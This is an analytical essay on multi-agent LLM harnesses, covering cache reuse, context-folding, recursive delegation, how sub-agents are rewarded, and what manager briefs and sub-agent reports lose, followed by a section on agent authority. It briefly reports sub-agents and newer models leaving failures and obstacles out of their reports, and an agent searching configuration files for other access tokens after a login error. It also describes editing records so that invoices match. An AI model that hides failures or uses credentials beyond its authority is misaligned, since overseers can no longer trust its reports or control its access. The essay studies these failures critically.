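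A cache can be reused only up to the first token where the new input differs from the old one. The system must recompute everything after that point, as *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) explains. A sub-agent that starts with a copy of the manager's context can therefore reuse the manager's cache if the harness reproduces the manager's input exactly. In the design of *[AAFLOW+] Stateful Operator Abstraction with Zero-Copy Distributed KV Cache Orchestration* (2026), parent and children share a single copy of the stored computation until their texts diverge. *SPORK* (2026) reports that, in a system that forks a model to guess its next tool call, reusing about 15,000 tokens of shared input cut the time to process them from 1.3 seconds to 0.05.

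The cost of running a copy of the manager depends almost entirely on whether the manager's history is read from the cache. If a manager with 150,000 tokens in its window starts 20 copies and each makes two calls, the copies process that history 40 times, for a total of 6 million tokens. That costs $48 at full price and $1.20 from the cache.

*Spine* (2026) describes a problem with fresh sub-agents: their input usually begins differently from the manager's, so ordinary caching can't reuse the manager's processing of a document. As a compromise, the harness in *ContextPipe* (2026) freezes the part of the manager's input that both agents need, such as system rules, tool descriptions and project information, and starts the sub-agent with an identical copy. If the 20 contract reviewers shared their 10,000 tokens of instructions this way, the forked job would cost $5.28, but one reviewer would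 have to start before the others to fill the cache.

New contexts also cause delays. In *SmoothAgent*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that summarising a history, moving parts of it to files and isolating work in sub-agents all force the server to process new input before it can produce the next token. Their system does this processing in advance in the background, which reduced the wait for the first token by up to a factor of 11.9.

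The contracts are a favourable case for sub-agents because no two sub-agents need the same text. That is why the table seems to contradict OpenAI's warning that sub-agents use more tokens than a comparable single agent. If each sub-agent also had to read a 30,000-token purchasing policy, that would add at least another 600,000 tokens. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) identifies this repeated reading as the main recurring overhead of its system, but does not measure it.

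### Context-Folding: branching and returning

Early multi-agent systems mostly followed a division of labour designed by a developer. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, trained a model to divide the work itself. The model calls a `branch` tool to name a sub-task, write instructions for it and move into a separate working context that begins with the main thread's context. It calls a `return` tool to write a message about the outcome and go back to the main thread. The harness then "folds" the branch, removing all its steps from the context and keeping only the message. It also rolls the cache back to the point where the branch began, so nothing before that point needs processing again.

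In the terms above, this method copies the main thread's context into each branch, makes the main thread wait for the result, and goes only one level deep, because a branch cannot open another. The main thread plans, and the branches search and edit. In one example, four branches reduced a history from 107,000 tokens to 6,000.

Training used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm makes the behaviour of successful attempts more likely. For each task the model made eight attempts, each with a reward R of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The algorithm compares every attempt with the average of its group. Sun and colleagues found that this was not enough to teach good folding, so they added a penalty Q for individual tokens:

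advantage = (clip(R + Q, 0, 1) − mean of R) / standard deviation of R

Training makes a token more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Q is −1 for a failed tool call, and for main-thread tokens once the main thread fills more than half the window, except in turns that open a branch. If a small model (GPT-5-nano) judges that a branch went outside its assigned sub-task, Q is −0.2 for all the branch's tokens. The clip function keeps R + Q between 0 and 1, so the penalties don't affect failed attempts, and a branch that exceeded its sub-task in a successful attempt still counts as 0.8.

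The model was Seed-OSS-36B, with a 32,768-token window and up to ten branches. The tests were 150 research questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which require information from several documents in a fixed collection, and the 500 programming problems of SWE-Bench Verified. Scores are the percentage of questions or problems solved.

| Agent | Window | Research | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long context, untrained | 327,000 | 47.8 | 55.2 |
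| One long context, trained | 327,000 | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| Summarising when full, trained | 32,000 | 52.7 | 55.0 |
| Folding, untrained | 32,000 | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| Folding, trained without penalties | 32,000 | 56.7 | 56.4 |
| Folding, trained with penalties | 32,000 | 62.0 | 58.0 |

Before training, folding did worse than giving the model a long window. After training, it beat the trained long-window agent by 12 research questions out of 150 and by 3 programming problems out of 500. The research result is encouraging, but the programming result is effectively a tie, though folding used a tenth of the window. GPT-5 with a long window and no folding solved 79.3% of the research questions and 71.8% of the programming problems, so a stronger model made more difference than better context management.

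On the research questions, ordinary training lengthened the main thread from about 12,000 tokens to 22,000, while training with penalties shortened it to under 8,000. With penalties, the share of programming branches that stayed within their sub-task rose from 47% to 75%, but a quarter still did something other than what the main thread had assigned. The judge compares a branch only with its own instructions and returned message, not with the user's request. A branch could therefore break a limit in the user's request without penalty if its instructions had left that limit out.

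Sun and colleagues also trained a version that could run several branches at once. It read 110 web pages per question, compared with 80 for the sequential version, but solved about the same share of questions (61.3%). They say this is because the questions require following one lead to the next, which leaves little to do in parallel. A task involving forty invoices would probably suit parallel branches better.

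### Recursive Language Models: delegation through code

A folding agent has to write each sub-task as a separate tool call, and the user's request has to fit in its context window. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a harness that removes both limits. The harness stores the user's whole input as a variable in a Python programming environment and gives the model only a description of it, such as its length and opening words. The model writes code to search the variable or cut it into pieces, and the code can call a language model on any piece. The harness runs the code and shows the model a shortened version of the code's printed output. This repeats until the code stores a final answer.

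The advantage is that a few lines of code can start many sub-agents. To check contracts for automatic renewal, the manager could write a loop that sends each one to a sub-agent with the same question, stores the answers in a list and counts them. Neither the contracts nor the individual answers need to enter the manager's context window.

Zhang and colleagues call the number of permitted levels of sub-calls the recursion depth. At depth 0 the model can only run code. At depth 1 the code can call an ordinary model, and at greater depths it can call another recursive system. In the main tests, GPT-5 was the manager and the cheaper GPT-5-mini answered the sub-calls. The four tests were questions about code, research questions with 1,000 documents (6 to 11 million tokens), OOLONG, and OOLONG-Pairs. OOLONG requires labelling and counting nearly every entry in a text, and OOLONG-Pairs requires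 comparing nearly all pairs of entries.

| Method, with GPT-5 | Code | Research | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input in the window | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
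| Recursive, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the research questions, most of the gain came from keeping the input outside the context window, and little came from recursion. The system reached 88% without any sub-calls, and an ordinary coding agent with the input in a file did better than every recursive version. Sub-calls helped when the answer depended on nearly all of the text. On OOLONG-Pairs, each further level of recursion raised the score, although that test has only 20 questions.

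Greater depth did not help every model. Qwen3-Coder's OOLONG score fell from 48% at depth 1 to 32% at depth 3. The model often made syntax errors, and at greater depth its sub-agents made them too. It also tended to delegate everything, starting thousands of sub-calls for basic tasks until the experimenters added a warning to its prompt. Even with GPT-5, a few runs were very expensive. At depth 2, an OOLONG question cost $1.10 on average, with a standard deviation of $3.25.

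Training also improved delegation through code. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,250 runs by the large Qwen3-Coder, discarded those that scored zero or ended after one turn, and repaired common formatting mistakes. They then trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B to imitate about 1,000 of the remaining runs, and its scores rose by a median of 28%. They trained it only in the manager's role because they reasoned that answering a sub-call is much like answering any other prompt.

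The design has two consequences for the officer's condition that the experiments did not test. If the condition is somewhere inside a long input, it may never reach the managing model's context window, because only the text the model's code prints goes there. And if the model writes one brief as a template for a loop, either all forty invoice checkers receive the condition in the same words or none of them receive it.

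### Training a model to spawn copies of itself

*Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) tests a harness with no programming environment and only two tools. `read_chunk` returns a given range of tokens from a document, and `spawn_subagent` starts a fresh copy of the model with any brief the model writes. Sub-agents have the same two tools and can spawn more. Each agent's whole conversation must fit in 8,000 tokens. When the tree reaches its size limit, the harness blocks further sub-agents and instructs the model to solve the problem directly.

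Existing models used these tools badly. GPT-5.4 and two open models sometimes tried to read the whole document themselves and sometimes passed the original question unchanged to a sub-agent. Claude Opus 4.6 divided documents sensibly but delegated far too much. It spent over $300 on a 100-question test and still overcounted.

Sandlund therefore trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on examples of correct delegation, created with the help of stronger models. For tasks where order doesn't matter, an agent splits its range in half and gives each half to a sub-agent, until the pieces are small enough to read. Each agent that split its range then combines the results from its sub-agents. For tasks where order matters, an agent reads one slice, updates a running result and passes it to the next agent with the rest of the document. Every agent in an example provided training data.

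In one training question, the agents must count the sections in which sentences with a proper noun outnumber those without one. A sub-agent that reads only half a section can't answer that, so it has to return a count of both kinds of sentence for each section it reads. Because repeating the question in the brief would fail, the first agent must work out that it needs these counts and ask for them, and every agent in between must pass the instruction on.

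The table compares the trained model with GPT-5.4, which had the whole document in its context window. RULER mainly tests finding and tracking items in long texts. Scores are percentages.

| Document length in tokens | 10,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 | 320,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, GPT-5.4 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 92.9 | 95.4 |
| RULER, trained model | 94.9 | 92.9 | 88.5 | 86.8 | 85.8 |
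| OOLONG, GPT-5.4 | 71.8 | 60.0 | 53.9 | 55.6 | 47.9 |
| OOLONG, trained model | 60.6 | 53.5 | 56.1 | 46.4 | 47.0 |

Sandlund concludes that the small model matches GPT-5.4 on OOLONG once documents exceed 40,000 tokens, but the results support this only loosely. The small model was slightly ahead at 80,000 tokens, nine points behind at 160,000 and about level at 320,000. Each length was tested with 30 questions. The result is still striking for agents that each see 8,000 tokens and were trained on documents of at most 14,000.

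The individual RULER tasks show where a long chain loses information. The model scored 100% at every length on finding a single hidden fact. On finding the most common words in a text, its score fell from 100% to 18%, because each agent returned a shortened tally that could omit words common in the whole text but less common in its piece. On tracking a variable through a chain of assignments, it fell from 100% to 64%. The trained strategy for that task passes a running result from agent to agent, and a document of 320,000 tokens needs at least 40 agents. If each handoff lost the result 1% of the time, the result would survive 40 handoffs only 67% of the time. The scores are rough because each task had only five questions at each length, but the pattern is consistent with small losses accumulating.

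The harness automatically copies the system prompt, including any background on the task, to every sub-agent. This is its one feature that could protect a constraint, because a constraint stored there would reach even the lowest sub-agents word for word. One that appears only in the briefs has to be restated by every agent along the way, and any of them could drop or change it.

### Mosaic: rewarding each session for its contribution

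Sandlund also tried reinforcement learning after training on examples, but the results varied widely and the model settled on simpler, weaker strategies. Part of the difficulty is deciding how to reward each sub-agent. A team may answer a question correctly even though some agents contributed nothing, or incorrectly because the manager misread a good report.

In *Mosaic*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat this as one problem for both compaction and forking. They divide an agent's run into sessions, each a stretch of work in one continuous context. Each compaction or sub-agent creates a new session. The usual method, which they call broadcasting, gives every token in every session the same advantage, based on the final outcome. Mosaic changes this in two ways.

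One change adjusts each run's advantage according to how many sessions it used. The algorithm ranks successful and failed runs separately, on a scale u from −1 for the fewest sessions to 1 for the most, and multiplies each run's ordinary advantage by 1 − 0.2u. A success with the fewest sessions therefore counts 1.2 times as much, and one with the most counts 0.8 times as much. Failed runs have a negative advantage, so the same formula penalizes a failure more heavily if the agent gave up after few sessions. The model learns to use additional sessions when a task needs them and to avoid them otherwise.

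The other change gives each session a reward of its own. Before and after the session, the algorithm measures how probable the model considers the correct answer, given what is in the manager's context:

session reward = average log-probability of the correct answer after − the same before

For a sub-agent, "before" is the moment of delegation and "after" is when its report has entered the manager's context. If the average log-probability rises from −2.0 to −1.2, the session's reward is 0.8. A report that misleads the manager gets a negative reward. The algorithm compares sessions only with others of the same type, because compactions typically gain less than ordinary work. It then adds the result to the run's advantage with a weight of 0.1. It leaves out the last session, which usually contains the answer.

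Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on 1,000 search tasks and tested it on the 1,266 questions of BrowseComp, which require persistent web searches. Sub-agents could not start sub-agents of their own. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the average number of sessions in brackets.

| Training | One session | With compaction | With sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
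| None | 23.2 (1.0) | 24.8 (1.7) | 21.6 (3.0) |
| On single sessions | 32.0 (1.0) | 34.7 (1.2) | 31.9 (2.1) |
| Broadcasting | – | 35.3 (3.2) | 31.4 (4.4) |
| Mosaic | – | 38.9 (2.4) | 32.5 (3.8) |

Mosaic improved accuracy over broadcasting by 3.6 points with compaction, while using fewer sessions, but by only one point with sub-agents. Its 32.5% with sub-agents was about six questions better than the 32.0% of a model that had trained on single sessions and never delegated. Forking made the untrained model slightly worse. Sub-agents brought almost no benefit for this model and this kind of task, which fits the finding of Sun and colleagues that parallel branches didn't help with similar questions.

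Xu and colleagues suggest that sub-agents are harder to reward because one report can influence several later sessions, so its immediate effect may differ from its real contribution. In the runs with sub-agents, the share of sessions that made the correct answer more probable rose from 27% before training to 51% after training with Mosaic.

The reward also requires a known correct answer and measures only correctness. Search questions don't include conditions such as "send nothing until I approve". If the officer's invoice task were used for this kind of training, a brief that omitted that condition would receive the same reward as one that included it, as long as the sub-agent's report was equally useful for the answer.

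## The brief and the report: what passes between manager and sub-agent

A sub-agent that starts with a fresh context has only the brief to work from, and its manager later sees only the report. If the sub-agent spent thirty steps trying to open a locked file, the manager learns of it only if the report mentions it.

*SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen et al., 2026) treats delegation as a way for one model to manage its own context, since the manager and the sub-agents can be the same model. On that view, the brief and the report are both summaries, and they can lose details just as compaction does. A compaction summary only has to let an agent continue its own task. The brief is arguably harder to write, because the manager has to work out what a sub-agent with a different and narrower job will need.

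### What a good brief contains

According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025), each sub-agent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. The company's first manager models wrote briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent then looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

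In their harness, Lan and colleagues instruct the manager to write as if to a new colleague joining the investigation, and to explain why the sub-task matters, what is already known, what is uncertain and which leads have failed. Sub-agents given only an instruction tended to search aimlessly or re-investigate facts the manager had already confirmed.

A brief can be too detailed. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that manager models at Cognition, the company that makes the programming agent Devin, gave overly prescriptive instructions about code they didn't know well. A manager that hasn't read the files can say what result it needs, but it can only guess at the steps.

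In the invoice case, a poor brief might be:

> Check invoices 11 to 20 against their purchase orders and get them ready for payment.

A better one would be:

> A finance officer has asked us to check 40 supplier invoices before any payment. You have invoices 11 to 20, and three other agents have the rest. Check the supplier, items, quantities, prices and account number on each invoice against its purchase order and delivery note. Use the document search and the purchase-order records. Don't contact suppliers or change any records. Return one line per invoice with its number, supplier, amount and account number, then "match", "mismatch" or "unclear", and the files you relied on. Include these details even for a match, because I will use them to look for duplicates across all 40. The officer's instruction on payments was "Send nothing until I approve." The officer has not approved any payment,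 and paying is not part of your task. The supplier on invoice 14 changed banks in March. I could not confirm the new account, so tell me what the files show. List any document you could not open and what you tried instead.

The first brief leaves the sub-agent to decide whether "ready for payment" means a list, a draft or a transfer, and it omits the officer's condition. It also makes duplicates hard to catch. If invoice 12 repeats invoice 31, no sub-agent sees both, and the manager can't compare them from a report that says only that all ten invoices match. The second brief is roughly 250 tokens, and the sub-agent will read about 100,000 tokens of documents, so shortening the brief would save almost nothing.

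### What a good report contains

A report should give the findings in the requested format, cite their sources, and state anything the sub-agent failed to do. Lan and colleagues require a citation for every important conclusion, because the manager can't otherwise distinguish a well-supported conclusion from an invented one. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 26.4% of their trained manager's tool calls opened a web page and only 11.1% were searches, which they attribute to the manager following citations to check them. In the invoice case, the manager could use a cited file name to check a doubtful mismatch by opening one purchase order instead of ten.

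A sub-agent can easily leave failures out of its report, because the report looks complete without them. It may also lack something that only the manager can supply. Cognition lets one model consult another, and Yan reports that the advising model often made up theories about a file that neither had opened. It was better for the advising model to tell the other to read the file and ask again.

### The dispute over splitting context

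In June 2025, Anthropic and Cognition published opposite advice about sub-agents within a day of each other. Anthropic reported that a manager running Claude Opus 4 with sub-agents running Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal research test. One task was to identify all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The manager and its sub-agents divided up the companies and found the answers, while Opus 4 alone searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

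Multi-agent systems also use more tokens. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many, which is nearly four times as many as a single agent. Token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a web-search test. Anthropic takes this as support for sub-agents, since they let a system use more tokens than one context window can hold. But we also can't tell from the 90.2% gain how much came from dividing the work and how much from doing more of it.

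Early versions started 50 sub-agents for simple questions and searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and their sub-agents distracted one another with updates. Anthropic responded by adding rules to the prompt that matched the number of agents to the task: one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four sub-agents for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research. It advised against using sub-agents when they all need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and noted that most programming has less work that can be done in parallel than research does.

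*Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) is mainly about programming. In Yan's example, a manager has to build a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One sub-agent builds a background that looks like Super Mario, and another builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. The manager then has to combine the two. Copying the user's request into both briefs would help only partly, since earlier conversation and tool results also affect what each sub-task means. Yan therefore argues that agents should share their full histories.

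Even that is not enough if the sub-agents work at the same time, because they cannot see what each other is doing. Every action involves unstated decisions, such as a drawing style, and these can conflict. Yan recommended a single agent that works through the task in sequence, with a separate model to compress the history of very long tasks. The argument rests on experience and an invented example. Compressing the history also loses details, and Yan conceded that it is hard to get right.

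The two companies disagreed less than their titles suggest, since one was mainly discussing tasks that involve reading and the other tasks that involve writing. Matching invoices is mostly reading, and whether invoice 12 matches its order doesn't depend on invoice 31. But the sub-agents still have to make some decisions that aren't written down. If an invoice includes a delivery charge that the order doesn't mention, one sub-agent may call it a mismatch and another may accept it.

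By April 2026, Cognition was using several agents itself, and Yan reported that they work well if only one of them makes changes and the others contribute advice or information. In Cognition's most successful arrangement, one agent writes code and another reviews it, finding an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe. This worked best when the two started with no shared context, which qualifies the earlier advice to share everything. Without shared context, the reviewer has to reason from the code itself, and its context window isn't full of the writer's history.

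Cognition's manager agents still had trouble with larger jobs. They wrongly assumed that sub-agents shared their state, and sub-agents didn't by default report discoveries that other sub-agents needed. Anthropic still sees a use for single agents. gu-log's *multi-agent*, a blog's index page, summarises an Anthropic guide that lists three cases for using several agents: irrelevant material crowding the context, work that can run in parallel, and specialisation.

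### Controlled comparisons

Neither company's account compares a single agent with a manager and sub-agents using the same model and a similar budget. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for web search. Each prompt asked for up to five independent facts, such as the release years of five books or the economic growth of four countries. Four models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B) answered either as a single agent with a search tool or as a manager that could search only through sub-agents. Some facts were from before the models' training cutoff and some from after. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

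| Set-up | Older facts | Recent facts |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 53 | 1 |
| One agent with search | 77 | 75 |
| Manager that must delegate | 77 | 66 |
| Manager that may delegate | 74 | 64 |

Delegation made little difference for facts the models might already know, but lowered scores by about ten points for facts they could not know. A tight search budget doesn't explain the drop, since the sub-agents together could make twice as many searches as the single agent. The effect varied greatly between models. When GPT-5 had to delegate, its accuracy on recent growth figures fell from 89% to 35%, but Qwen3-30B improved in six of its eight comparisons. Five short facts also need little context, so the test was unlikely to show the main advantage of separate context windows.

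*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 166 longer tasks from areas such as course administration, online retail and academic research. Many of them end in a spreadsheet, a presentation or an e-mail. Eight models worked on each task, first alone and then with the option of using specialised sub-agents. Annotators had judged that 77 of the tasks didn't need sub-agents. The table shows how the option changed each model's success rate, how many tasks it newly solved or newly failed, and how often it delegated when it didn't need to.

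| Model | Change in success (points) | Newly solved / newly failed | Unneeded delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +10.2 | 26 / 9 | 16.8% |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | +10.2 | 20 / 3 | 59.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | +4.2 | 16 / 9 | 64.9% |
| MiniMax-M3 | +3.6 | 26 / 20 | 9.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +1.2 | 7 / 5 | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.0 | 11 / 11 | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −4.2 | 15 / 22 | 29.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | −21.7 | 9 / 45 | 93.5% |

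Some of the gains have little to do with delegation. Ding and colleagues count 625 cases in which the version with sub-agents succeeded where the single agent failed, or succeeded with fewer steps or at lower cost. In 305 of them, including 89 of Kimi K3's 130, the manager delegated nothing, so the improvement came from the different prompt or from chance. Qwen's gain is better evidence that delegation helps, since Ding and colleagues trace 14 of its 20 newly solved tasks to delegation. The harness was a version of Kimi-Code, made by Kimi K3's developer, and its delegation tools may have suited that model better than the others.

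The experimenters also gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the annotators' plan, which specified what to delegate and when. The model succeeded on the tasks it delegated about as often as when it worked alone. By the ratios that Ding and colleagues report, its successful runs took about 13% fewer sequential steps but cost about 3.2 times as much.

Choosing a better-suited sub-agent doesn't necessarily improve results. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let managers pick from eleven models. When managers could look up each model's record, the share of sub-tasks that went to the most suitable model rose from 14.2% to 29.5%, but average performance didn't measurably change. Gao and colleagues estimate that managers would have scored 15 to 31 points higher with perfect delegation, though they describe this as an optimistic ceiling. The chosen model saw only the text of the sub-task, so even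 a well-suited model could receive a poor brief.

### What the brief loses or distorts

A brief can change the task as well as leave things out. In tests by Stojanovska and colleagues, one prompt asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 had no information about the book and asked a sub-agent for the release year of a song with that title. The sub-agent answered 2015, which was right for the song but not the novel. For another new novel, *The Calamity Club*, GPT-5's brief asked about a film. Evidence of the book appeared three times in the search results, but the sub-agent still guessed 1913, and the manager passed that on.

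Managers often add such details, and for familiar books the additions are usually right. When GPT-5 had to delegate and specified the kind of work, it was correct for 93% of older books but only 6% of recent ones. It also made wrong assumptions when it searched by itself, though less often. A single agent has both its assumption and the search results in context, so it can notice a conflict, whereas a sub-agent has only the brief and may treat the assumption as part of the task. Forbidding additions could also do harm, because a correct author's name helps a sub-agent find the right book.

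*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well models build agents for business tasks, measured omissions by looking for one exact name. In the researchers' own harness, a manager interviews a simulated client, and a coding sub-agent, which sees only the manager's brief, writes the program. In three of the seven tasks, the program receives documents in a field called `file_data`. The standing instructions given to the manager contain that name, but nothing tells the manager to copy it into the brief.

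In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the manager never passed the name on. In the three tasks with documents, the rate was 23%. One manager, running Claude Opus 4.8, wrote that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The sub-agent's program looked for fields called `content`, `data` and `b64`, so it never received the contract it was supposed to review.

Stronger models did better, though not uniformly. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the name in 18 builds each. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost it in 4 of 18, and gpt-oss-120b in 8. Of the 29 losses, 24 occurred in the task of reviewing documents for compliance. In that task, builds that lost the name scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the others, although part of the gap is probably because weaker models lost the name more often.

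Field names are easy to count because each one is either in the brief or not. The client's answers and the rules of the business are harder to trace, so the total loss is probably larger. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the sub-agent the specification as a file, so the manager would not have to restate it, but they have not tested this yet. Three of the models also ran in their developers' own harnesses, where the agent that writes the code reads the specification itself, and the agent read the documents in every one of those builds.

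### What the report leaves out

Websites often block automated visitors. In the search experiment, single agents still answered about 73% of the questions correctly after being blocked, compared with 54% when the manager had to delegate and 52% when it could choose whether to delegate. A single agent receives the refusal directly and can look elsewhere, but a manager has only the sub-agent's report. In one case, a sub-agent couldn't open a World Bank page and didn't report this, so the manager kept sending requests that ran into the same problem.

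Stojanovska and colleagues then told sub-agents to report every page they couldn't open. When delegation was compulsory, GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth figures rose from 35% to 44%, still far below the 89% it reached alone. gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 73% to 64%. Asking sub-agents to report failures is sensible, but on this evidence it doesn't reliably restore the lost accuracy.

Managers also sometimes rejected correct reports. One sub-agent gave the right year, 2016, for the novel *A Gathering of Shadows*, but the manager believed it was 2022 and concluded that the sub-agent was wrong. Managers openly challenged only 0.2 to 0.3% of correct reports. More often they ordered the same work again, after 6.4% of correct reports on older facts and 8.8% on recent ones. A second attempt can be a reasonable check, especially if the first report gives no sources, but it uses up some of the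 savings from delegation.

Believing a bad report seems to do more damage. In the tests by Ding and colleagues, failures or unchecked results passed from one agent to the next explained more than half of the 124 newly failed tasks, including 33 of GPT-5.6-Sol's 45. In one of these tasks, a sub-agent analysing the workload of teaching assistants took only a few steps and returned a summary that left out necessary details. The sub-agents that prepared the spreadsheet and the e-mails relied on that summary, and the task failed after 41 steps. The same model had solved it alone in 21 steps.

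Newer models don't necessarily report obstacles better. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that in two of its tests, the models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. Added instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. A sub-agent with this tendency might return results for nine invoices without mentioning a tenth file that it couldn't open.

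### Training a model to write better briefs

Lan and colleagues tried to improve delegation first with instructions and then with training. They ran an existing model, DeepSeek V3.2, on 200 BrowseComp questions. It scored 47.7% in an ordinary research harness and 50.0% when they only added a tool for starting sub-agents. With their full set of instructions, the score rose to 57.7%. The instructions encourage delegation, require fuller briefs and cited reports, and leave decisions about the direction of the research to the manager. The experiment tested these changes together, so it doesn't show how much the fuller briefs contributed.

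The smaller Tongyi DeepResearch, a model with 30 billion parameters, never used the sub-agent tool when given instructions alone, so Lan and colleagues trained it on recorded runs from their harness. In some runs one model played both roles, while in others a stronger manager worked with a weaker sub-agent. They expected that unreliable reports would force the manager to divide the work more carefully and check the results. They kept only runs in which the manager's final answer was correct, and removed those with repeated identical tool calls or citations of sources that didn't exist.

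After training, the model scored 68.1% on the full BrowseComp test, up from 43.4%. It also became better at research without delegation, scoring 52.0% on a 200-question subset with sub-agents disabled, compared with 43.5% for the original model. Roughly a third of the improvement may therefore not depend on delegation. Another model of the same size, MiroThinker-1.7-mini, reached 67.9% with a different method of managing its context. The training clearly taught the model to delegate productively, but the result doesn't show that delegation works better than a well-trained alternative.

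### Tasks that suit delegation

Task structure matters more than the number of agents. According to Stojanovska and colleagues, a 2026 study by Kim and colleagues, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, found that the benefits of coordination depend on the task's structure and the model's ability, and that overhead can outweigh those benefits.

The case for delegation is strongest when a task divides into independent parts, each part requires a lot of reading, and the result is short and easy to check. Anthropic's search for board members fits this description, as does an MS-Eval task that involved reading many pages of course information. Kimi K3 working alone reached the 100-step limit on that task without finishing, but it finished in 67 steps when sub-agents read different pages in parallel. Parallel searches can also save time even when they don't improve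 the answer. Anthropic reports that parallel sub-agents and tool calls cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions.

To save steps, however, sub-agents have to run at the same time. On another course-administration task, GLM-5.3 ran sub-agents in parallel and saved 13 steps over working alone. GPT-5.6-Sol called four of them one after another and took 63 steps for a task it could do alone in 25. Cognition's experience supports delegating review even when nothing runs in parallel, because the reviewer's separate context is useful in itself.

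The evidence is weakest for short lookups, for subjects the manager knows too little about to describe correctly, and for work whose parts must agree in ways nobody has specified. In the finance officer's job, sub-agents could reasonably read and match the forty invoice files. One agent needs to see all forty results to search for duplicates, and a single agent should prepare the payments because conflicting decisions would do the most harm there.

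## What authority is, and how agents misread it

An agent's authority is what the principal has permitted it to do in the principal's name. The agent that prepares the finance officer's payments has authority to read the files, match them and draft the payments. It will already have the payment tool, but it will have authority to send the payments only once the officer approves.

### Authority, ability and information

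In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu distinguish authority from capability. People keep the two apart through rules and professional norms. They argue that software will do whatever it technically can unless its designers add controls. This claim is too strong for language models, which have learned many human norms from text and, in tests by Ying and colleagues, usually respected a constraint they could see.

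An agent's list of tools is a poor guide to its authority. The agent may have the payment tool for later use, and without the tool it might still be able to instruct the bank from the officer's mail account.

The task describes the result the agent should reach, and authority determines what the agent may do to reach it. An agent could make all forty invoices match by editing the purchase orders, but the officer would be unlikely to accept that as help. When an agent can't finish the task within its authority, it should stop and report why.

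Information doesn't confer authority either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. With such a token the agent could have continued, but whoever issued the token may have meant it for other work. Similarly, an agent that knows the officer approved this supplier last month may expect the same answer today, but it still has to wait for that answer.

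An agent can exceed its authority just by reading. Bucci and Lu hold that a system exercises authority only when it commits resources or changes something, not when it analyses or recommends. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) counts every retrieval of outside data as an action that needs authorisation. This second view fits the invoice case better, because a sub-agent that opened the officer's salary letters while looking for delivery notes would overstep its authority without changing anything.

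So nobody can judge from a tool call alone whether the agent had authority for it. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, make this precise by judging each action against an execution context:

Cₜ = (p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ, Eₜ, S_auth,ₜ, G)

Here p is the user's prompt, Tr the history of actions and results, M the agent's memory, E the state of the outside systems, S_auth the sources whose identity the system has confirmed, and G a map of who may access what. An action is secure only if the agent is pursuing an objective the user authorised, the action serves that objective, the instruction came from a confirmed source, and information stays within its permitted bounds. The same call to pay invoice 17 is a violation at ten o'clock and legitimate at eleven if the officer approves the payment in between.

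### Express, implied and apparent authority

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) is an influential summary of American law on people who act for others. It treats a computer program as its user's instrument and not as an agent in the legal sense, so its categories apply to language models only by analogy.

An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to act. The authority is express if the principal stated it, and implied if the act is necessary or incidental to what the principal asked for, or follows from custom or past dealings. For example, an officer who asks an agent to check an invoice sent as an attachment has implicitly authorized it to open the attachment.

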